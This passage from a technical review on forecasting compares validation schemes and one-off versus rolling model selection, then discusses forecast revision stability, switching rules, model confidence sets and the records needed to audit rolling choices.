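In *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?*, Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2020) compared five-fold cross-validation with forward validation, which tests models only on the last 25% of the available data. They forecast US industrial production, unemployment, consumer prices, housing starts and the difference between long-term and short-term interest rates, one month to two years ahead, from 1980 to 2017. They used each method to choose settings such as the number of lags, and repeated the choice every two years. Both methods were therefore rolling, as in the stock return study, and differed only in which past errors they used to choose the settings.

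The next table covers two families of linear models: autoregressions and models that add a few common factors from 134 economic series. It shows the change in R², in percentage points, compared with choosing the settings by BIC, a criterion that weighs a model's fit against its number of parameters. The figures add up the study's separate estimates for normal times and recessions:

| Choice of settings | Autoregressions, normal times | Autoregressions, recessions | Factor models, normal times | Factor models, recessions |
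|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation | −0.2 | +3.2 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| Forward validation | −1.5 | +0.1 | −1.1 | −4.1 |

Forward validation did worse in all four columns, and the difference was larger in recessions. The recession figures for factor models are imprecise, but the pattern was similar when Goulet Coulombe and colleagues included nonlinear models and other kinds of shrinkage. Five-fold cross-validation was at least as good as forward validation for almost all variables and horizons. Forward validation failed mostly during recessions, in forecasts of production, unemployment and interest rates.

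They suggest that small models do better in expansions and large ones in recessions, so settings chosen on recent calm data are wrong when a recession begins. The dates support this explanation. At the start of 1990, the most recent 25% of their data ran from mid-1982 to the end of 1989 and included only the final months of one recession, while cross-validation averaged over the whole period since 1960, which included several recessions. *Macroeconomic Predictions using Payments Data and Machine Learning* (2022) raises the same problem with validation that moves forward in time, and deals with it by drawing validation points at random from a larger set of dates.

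Part of the difference may come from the size of the test set rather than from recessions. Testing on a quarter of the sample instead of all of it roughly doubles the standard error of the average loss. A forward scheme that tested on more of the sample would reduce this disadvantage, but Goulet Coulombe and colleagues didn't include one.

Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, found the opposite ranking for a different task. The study used simulated series with slowly changing coefficients and daily prices of S&P 500 stocks from 1990 to 2015. On the stock data, forward schemes gave the best estimates of future error and shuffled cross-validation gave the worst, with a difference of around 10% of the error itself. In the simulations, cross-validation gave the best estimates when the coefficients stayed constant, but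 its disadvantage grew as the drift became stronger.

These results are compatible. Schnaubelt measured how accurately each scheme estimates a loss, but a scheme can estimate losses poorly and still rank the models well, as Cerqueira and colleagues found for shuffled cross-validation. The studies also cover different kinds of change. Recessions recur, so errors from the last recession may be a better guide to the next one than last year's errors. Capponi and colleagues give the same explanation for why long windows sometimes did well in the recessions they studied.

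### Standard forecasting benchmarks

Choosing a model repeatedly instead of once makes little difference on the M4 competition's series. The closest thing to a direct test is Katz's comparison of exponential smoothing models for monthly series, in which keeping the same model form throughout raised the error by less than 1% compared with choosing again every month. Katz selected models by AICc instead of cross-validation, and all the candidates belonged to one family, so switching could not help much.

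In Cerqueira and colleagues' study, one-off selection typically came within 0.28% of the best fixed model on daily series, but the spread of the results implies that the gap was at least 0.68% on a quarter of those series. They didn't test rolling selection or averaging.

A model chosen by cross-validation can also be less accurate than a benchmark used without any selection. *4Cast Lab* (2026) reports a test on 59 M4 series, in which cross-validation chose among ten models and the benchmark was usually a random walk. At a horizon of 12 periods, the chosen model had a lower error than the benchmark on 36% of the series. It was significantly better on only 8% and significantly worse on 17%. The best of the ten models in hindsight would have beaten the benchmark on 68% of the series, but part of that figure is luck, because the lowest of ten noisy errors tends to understate that model's true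 error.

At the horizon where it did best, the chosen model beat the benchmark on 69% of the series, significantly so on 44%, and was significantly worse on 5%. Even with the test data, the researchers could not identify a clear winner, because on average about four or five of the ten models could still be the best at 90% confidence. Rolling selection would have to distinguish the same models from fewer forecast errors, so it isn't an obvious remedy. Including the benchmark in the candidate pool is a simpler one.

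One-off selection also did well in Zhu and Timmermann's tests on stock returns, where keeping a constant forecast was usually at least as good as switching.

### When each procedure won

A simple calculation explains much of this pattern. Suppose one of two models is better by a quarter of the standard deviation of the loss gap, and the gaps are independent. A forecaster who averages the last 12 gaps picks the worse model 19% of the time in stable conditions. After the models swap places, the forecaster is wrong about half the time over the next 12 months, while the old gaps leave the window. The table shows the expected number of months with the worse model in a ten-year test, compared with a forecaster who picked the better model at the start and kept it:

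| What happens in 120 months | One-off choice | Rolling choice, 12-month window |
|---|---|---|
| The ranking never changes | 0 | 23 |
| The models swap places for 12 months, then swap back | 12 | 31 |
| The models swap places for the last 60 months | 60 | 27 |

The one-off forecaster does better unless the reversal lasts for a substantial part of the test. With more observations per month, the rolling forecaster makes fewer mistakes without responding any later. This is a reason to expect rolling selection to do better with thousands of test questions a year than with one economic outcome a month.

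Thomas and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of how old the evidence is. They trained pairs of small language models, one on all web text up to a given date and the other on only the last five years of it. They used past evaluations to predict which of the two would do better on the next year's text. Predictions from the latest yearly evaluation were right in 97% of cases across three kinds of text. With five-year-old evaluations, the success rate on general web text fell to 51%, no better than chance. On medical and scientific papers, however, old evaluations worked about as well as new ones. A forecaster could therefore have kept one choice for five years with little loss on those papers, but would have needed to choose again for general web text.

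## Stability and interpretability of rolling choices

A forecaster who keeps choosing between models will sometimes revise the forecast for a date even though the new data contain little information about that date. Such revisions disrupt plans and are hard to explain to users. Switching models less often avoids some of them but delays the response to a real change in the series.

### Changing models and changing forecasts

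The switch rate measures how unstable a selection is. It is the share of origins at which the forecaster picks a different model from the one picked at the previous origin. For an ensemble, the forecaster can add up the absolute changes in the weights and halve the total. The result is 0 if no weight moves and 1 if all of it moves to other models. For example, if B's weight rises from 0.49 to 0.71 and A's falls by the same amount, the result is 0.22.

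Users mostly notice revisions to the forecast for a given date. *On Forecast Stability* (2023) uses the term "vertical stability" for agreement between forecasts made at different origins for the same date. "Horizontal stability" means that forecasts made at one origin for successive dates are close to each other.

A switch causes only part of a revision. Suppose the forecaster uses model A in March and forecasts June sales of 100. In April, A's forecast for June rises to 103, while B's is 110. If the forecaster switches to B, the published forecast rises by 10, of which 3 comes from new data and 7 from the switch:

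revision = (A's new forecast − A's old forecast) + (B's new forecast − A's new forecast).

Switching between the two models does no harm if they give the same forecast for June. A forecaster who never switches still makes the revisions in the first bracket.

The simplest measure of revisions is their average absolute size. Kandrika Pritularga and Nikolaos Kourentzes proposed "congruence", the standard deviation of all the forecasts made for one date, averaged over dates. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ma, Pomazkin and colleagues, 2026) compares several such measures, including the Flip-Flop Index from weather forecasting. This index is the sum of the absolute revisions minus the range of the forecasts, divided by the length of the sequence. If the forecasts for June are 100, 103, 107 and 110, the revisions add up to 10 and the range is 10, so the index is zero. If they are 100, 110, 100 and 110, the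 revisions add up to 30 and the range is still 10, which leaves 20 before the division. The standard deviations of the two sequences are much closer, at 3.8 and 5, so the index is better at picking out a selector that switches back and forth.

None of these measures uses the outcome, so a forecast that never changes gets a perfect score. They are useful only alongside a measure of accuracy.

### What revisions cost

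Van Belle, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts*, simulated a seller of a perishable product who orders stock three periods ahead and can adjust the order twice. Extra units cost 20% to 30% more at the first adjustment, cancelling a unit costs 30% to 50% of its price, and both surcharges double at the second adjustment. The seller uses one of two forecasters. One starts too high or too low and approaches the truth from that side, while the other jumps from one side to the other. They are equally accurate at every horizon, but the jumpy forecaster's revisions are three times as large. The table shows the average profit per period for two selling prices:

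| Ordering strategy | Price 10, jumpy | Price 10, steady | Price 5, jumpy | Price 5, steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most profitable order for each new forecast | 162.5 | 163.8 | 63.6 | 65.0 |
| Median forecast at first, most profitable order at the end | 162.4 | 164.4 | 63.2 | 65.4 |
| No order until the last period | 150.7 | 150.7 | 52.3 | 52.3 |

When the seller ordered early, steady forecasts raised profit by 0.8% to 3.5% over jumpy ones. Waiting for the last forecast avoided all revisions but gave 7% to 18% less profit than ordering early on the jumpy forecasts. Revisions reduced profit, but much less than having no early forecast did. The example is artificial because both forecasters' errors follow a fixed pattern that an attentive seller could learn and correct.

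The evidence on trust is mostly anecdotal. Van Belle and colleagues quote the economist William Nordhaus, who wrote in 1987 of a forecaster who smoothed his forecasts because a more accurate but jumpy one "would drive his customers crazy". They add that unstable forecasts can prompt people to adjust them by hand, and that small manual adjustments often make forecasts worse.

### How often chance alone changes the leader

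Suppose two models are equally good, with monthly loss gaps that are independent and normally distributed around zero. The forecaster picks the model with the lower average loss over the last W months. This month's average gap and next month's share W − 1 of their W gaps, so the correlation between them is 1 − 1/W. Two normal variables with mean zero and correlation ρ have opposite signs with probability arccos(ρ)/π. The leader therefore changes from one month to the next with probability

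arccos(1 − 1/W)/π.

The monthly switch rate is 23% for a four-month window, 13% for 12 months and 6.5% for 48 months. It is roughly 0.45/√W, where W is the window length in months, so halving the rate requires a window four times as long. Over ten years, a forecaster with a 12-month window would switch about 16 times between two models that never differ in expected accuracy. These switches do not raise the expected loss, but each one changes the forecast by the full difference between the two models' forecasts.

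Discounting older losses makes the leading model change more often. With a discount factor of δ, successive scores have a correlation of δ, so the probability that the leader changes from one month to the next is arccos(δ)/π. For δ = 0.9 that is 14%, compared with 10% for the equally noisy plain average of 19 months. The discounted score gives the latest month more weight, so one unusual loss is more likely to change the leader.

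The switch rate is a poor guide to whether the switches are justified. If one model is permanently better by a quarter of the gap's standard deviation, a 12-month window still changes the leader in about 9% of months, or about once a year. If the models are equally good, a correlation of 0.5 between successive gaps lowers the rate from 13% to 8%, so leads last longer even though neither model is better.

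### Switching less often

Requiring a minimum lead before switching makes switches less frequent. For two equally good models and a discount factor of 0.9, a standard approximation gives a switch about every 40 months, instead of every seven, if the required lead is one standard error of the discounted average gap. The minimum also delays useful switches. If a lead of half the monthly gap's standard deviation suddenly passes from one model to the other, the expected score takes 13 months to justify a switch, compared with seven without the minimum. If the new lead is smaller than the minimum, only chance variation in the scores can trigger a switch, however long the lead lasts.

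A switching penalty sets the minimum lead according to the cost of a switch. Between months 9 and 12, B's loss averaged 2.5 points a month less than A's. If revising plans costs the equivalent of 10 points of loss, switching to B is worthwhile only if that lead lasts more than four months. In general, the minimum lead is the cost of a switch divided by the number of months the forecaster expects the lead to last. The cost and the duration are both hard to estimate, and the cost has to be in the same units as the loss. However, a planner may find it easier to judge the cost of a revision than to choose a statistical threshold.

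A holding period allows a new choice only every H months. As long as H is no longer than the window, two successive choices share W − H gaps, so the formula becomes arccos(1 − H/W)/π for each review. The table shows the result for a 12-month window and two equally good models:

| Months between reviews | Chance of a switch at each review | Switches per year | Average added delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
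| 1 | 13% | 1.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 23% | 0.9 | 1 |
| 6 | 33% | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 50% | 0.5 | 5.5 |

Choosing a model from a 12-month average and holding it for six months gives slightly fewer switches than choosing monthly from a 48-month average, which gives 0.8 a year. It also responds faster to change. If the performance gap between two models reverses but stays the same size, the expected 48-month average takes about 24 months to change sign, while the 12-month rule takes about 8.5 months, including the wait for the next choice. However, a 12-month average more often picks the worse model when two models really differ.

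### Keeping every model that could be the best

The model confidence set, which Peter Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason published in 2011, replaces the single winner with a group:

1. Start with all the candidates.
2. Test whether they all have the same expected loss.
3. If the test rejects this, remove the model that did worst relative to the others, allowing for noise, and repeat the test on the rest.
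4. Stop when the test no longer rejects, and keep the remaining models.

If the test's assumptions hold, a 90% set contains the best model with at least about 90% probability. A forecaster can keep the current model as long as it stays in the set, or average all the models in it. Over the full twelve months, the set contains both A and B because their average gap is tiny compared with its standard error. A test on the last four months alone would exclude A even at 95% confidence, but choosing those months because they look different makes the test reject too often.

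With two models, keeping the current one until it leaves the 90% set means that the other must lead by about 1.6 standard errors before it is chosen. With a 12-month window and a reversal in which the lead is half a standard deviation, this doubles the expected delay in switching from six months to about twelve. The set can also remain large. In the tests on M4 competition series in the previous section, four or five of the ten models could still be the best on average. A large set is inconvenient for someone who needs one model, but it reflects the evidence more accurately than a ranking from first to tenth.

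### Smoothing the forecasts themselves

Averaging the models' forecasts instead of selecting one also makes revisions smaller, and shrinking the weights towards equality reduces them further.

Rakshitha Godahewa and co-authors instead average over time, blending each new forecast with the previous one for the same date. Suppose a switch of models raises the forecast for June from 100 to 110. If the last published forecast gets half the weight and the new forecasts stay at 110, the forecaster publishes 105, then 107.5 and 108.75. This works with any model or sequence of models, but it delays the response to useful new information as much as the response to noise.

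Van Belle and colleagues compared blending with a neural network trained to avoid revisions. The network forecasts a full probability distribution, and training adds a penalty for differences between its forecasts for the same date from successive origins. They used 48,000 monthly series from the M4 competition and the daily sales of 3,049 Walmart products. The table shows changes relative to the same network without blending or a penalty. An increase in CRPS means a worse forecast:

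| Method | Monthly series: CRPS | Monthly series: revisions | Walmart sales: CRPS | Walmart sales: revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small training penalty | +0.5% | −26% | +0.5% | −60% |
| Larger training penalty | +5.0% | −57% | +5.0% | −86% |
| Blend, 25% on last published forecast | +0.8% | −22% | +0.1% | −26% |
| Blend, 50% | +3.9% | −43% | +0.6% | −50% |
| Blend, 75% | +11.5% | −67% | +1.5% | −72% |
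| First forecast never revised | +29.2% | −100% | +4.3% | −100% |

On both datasets, giving up a little accuracy greatly reduced revisions, which suggests that many revisions contained little useful information. The effect of reducing revisions further depended on the data. Never revising made the forecasts 29% worse for the monthly series but only 4% worse for the Walmart sales, where recent observations apparently added little. These trade-offs come from the test data, so a forecaster who had to fix the settings in advance might do slightly worse.

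Ma and colleagues trained a seasonal autoregressive model on hourly M4 series with a score that rewards both accuracy and small revisions. The variance among forecasts for the same hour was 15.8% lower than with standard fitting. The squared error was 3.9% higher one hour ahead but lower from the third hour onwards, by up to about 6%. That improvement may not come from rewarding small revisions, because the new score also covers many horizons, while standard fitting concentrates on the next hour.

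Neither of these studies switched between models. The closest evidence on switching comes from work on how often to update a model. According to Van Belle and colleagues, Spiliotis and Petropoulos found that exponential smoothing forecasts became more stable when the forecaster changed the model's form less often and re-estimated fewer parameters. For a method based on decision trees, though, less frequent updates made the forecasts slightly less stable. Zanotti (2025), in *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten models that each learn from many series at once, using daily M4 series and two sets of retail sales. Retraining less often kept the forecasts at least as stable, and in many cases made them more stable.

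### Adaptive selection without more trading

For an investor, unstable forecasts mean more trading. Capponi and colleagues measured monthly turnover by adding up the absolute daily changes in portfolio weights, so a turnover of 12 means trades worth 12 times the portfolio. The mean-variance portfolios weight industries by forecast returns and risks, and the signed portfolios use only the sign of each forecast:

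| Selection method | Mean-variance turnover | Signed turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive window (ATOMS) | 11.94 | 3.22 |
| Last 32 months | 16.39 | 5.46 |
| Last 128 months | 13.87 | 4.09 |
| All history | 12.45 | 3.53 |
| Five-fold cross-validation, last 36 months | 11.31 | 3.01 |
| Regime-switching model | 20.40 | 10.62 |

The adaptive window led to 27% less mean-variance trading than the 32-month window, and slightly less than using all history. So adapting the window doesn't necessarily increase trading, and a short fixed window can lead to more of it. Cross-validation, which was also a rolling method here, had the lowest turnover of the six methods.

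The portfolios would change every day even with one fixed model, because its inputs change, so turnover isn't a count of model switches. A model with bolder forecasts may also cause more trading than one with cautious forecasts, even without any switch between them.

The published returns hardly reflect the difference in trading because Capponi and colleagues assume a trading cost of 0.04% a year and divide it by 252 trading days. A monthly turnover of 12 therefore costs only about 0.002% of the portfolio. Low turnover would matter much more if each trade cost 0.04% of its value. Trading would then cost the adaptive portfolio about 0.48% a month and the 32-month portfolio about 0.66%.

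### What a switch or a weight explains

A switch from model A to model B shows that B had the lower recent loss, but not why. The process may have changed, A's parameters may be out of date, one of A's inputs may contain a mistake, or B may have been lucky. Each explanation calls for a different response, and it is rarely possible to tell them apart from the losses alone.

The length of an adaptive window is also hard to interpret. Capponi and colleagues interpret their method's shorter window in the 2001 recession as a sign that data from the 1990s had become uninformative. But they caution that several windows can perform about equally well, and that they do not aim to identify a single best one. A change in the chosen window from 30 to 90 months may therefore mean very little.

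Weights are hardest to interpret when the models are similar. Suppose two forecasts have the same error variance and their errors have a correlation of 0.99. The best weights are equal, but putting all the weight on either model raises the error variance by only 0.5%. Because accuracy barely depends on the weights, they are hard to estimate from past errors. A regression on 60 months of errors estimates each weight with a standard error of about 0.9, compared with 0.11 when the correlation is 0.5. One model's estimated weight could be 1.2 one year and −0.3 a few years later, even if neither model had changed.

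Inverse-error weights would stay close to one half in this case, but they depend on which other models are in the pool. If the forecaster adds a near-copy of A to a pool of A and B and weights all three equally, A's approach gets two thirds of the weight instead of half. The total weight of each group of similar models is more informative than the individual weights, and so is the amount the ensemble's loss would rise without that group.

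Ballarin and colleagues show how differently weights can behave in two ensembles with similar accuracy. They tracked the weights in their pools of neural networks, which forecast US economic growth, from 2008 to 2019. In one pool, each network had a single internal memory for all its data. AdaHedge kept the weights almost equal until the second quarter of 2010, and the networks' ranking never settled after that. In the other pool, each network had separate memories for monthly and daily data. By early 2009, AdaHedge had put more than 30% of the weight on one network, and five networks soon held over 80%. This pool's squared error was only 5% lower than the first's.

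Accuracy differed more between the two pools with follow-the-leader, which uses the network with the lowest cumulative loss. The leader kept changing until mid-2012 in the first pool but settled within a year in the second, where the error was 15% lower. The two pools contain different networks, so the comparison doesn't show that stable weights caused the better forecasts.

Ballarin and colleagues argue that stable weights make an ensemble easier to understand because they show it gradually selecting a model. The weights do show this, but the selected network is one of many random draws with the same settings, so knowing which one was selected explains little about the economy. A stable choice can also be wrong. Follow-the-leader would stay with A from month 2 to month 13, even though B had been better for the last four months.

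### Records for one-off and rolling choices

A one-off choice is easy to document, but nothing in the procedure shows when it has become a bad one. Ballarin and colleagues used cross-validation on data up to 2007 to pick one network from a pool of 1,000, then kept it for the next 48 quarters. They did this for 16 kinds of pool, with 100 random versions of each. The chosen network's median rank in the test period ranged from 6th to 311th, depending on the kind of pool.

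On average, follow-the-leader's error was 1.5% to 31% lower than the fixed choice's, and AdaHedge's was 2% to 30% lower. The equal-weight average did worse than the fixed choice for every kind of pool. But all 1,600 pools forecast the same 48 quarters, which began with a financial crisis, so these results are strong evidence about that period and much weaker evidence about others.

A middle course is to choose a model once and then monitor it. *Long-Term Operational Planning Using Scenario-Based System Load Forecasting* (Debnath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes how a power company in Virginia does this. The company compared six methods of forecasting daily peak demand, using rolling-origin evaluation and a separate test year. The most accurate was LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. An automated system retrains the model as data arrive and checks its recent errors. If accuracy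 declines, the company can update or replace the model.

A rolling choice needs a longer record, which the forecaster should save at each origin before the outcome is known:

- the date, and the data as they stood then, since later revisions can change past losses;
- every candidate's forecast, including those not in use, and the version of each model;
- the selection rule and its settings, with the date on which the forecaster last changed them;
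- the losses known at that date, and the leader's margin over the next model in standard errors;
- the chosen model or weights, the published forecast and any adjustment by hand;
- the forecasts from the original one-off choice and from the equal-weight average, for comparison.

With this record, someone else can rerun the rule and reproduce every choice. They can also split each revision into the part due to new data and the part due to a switch, and compare the number of switches with the number expected by chance.

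The forecaster can also use the record to test whether switching helped, by comparing the new model's losses with the old model's over the following months. With a four-month window, the forecaster in the example switched from A to B for month 11. B's losses were lower than A's by 2 in month 11 and 3 in month 12, so the switch had reduced the total loss by 5 points by the end of the year. One such result could be luck, but if the average reduction over many switches is close to zero, the forecaster could have kept one model and avoided the revisions.
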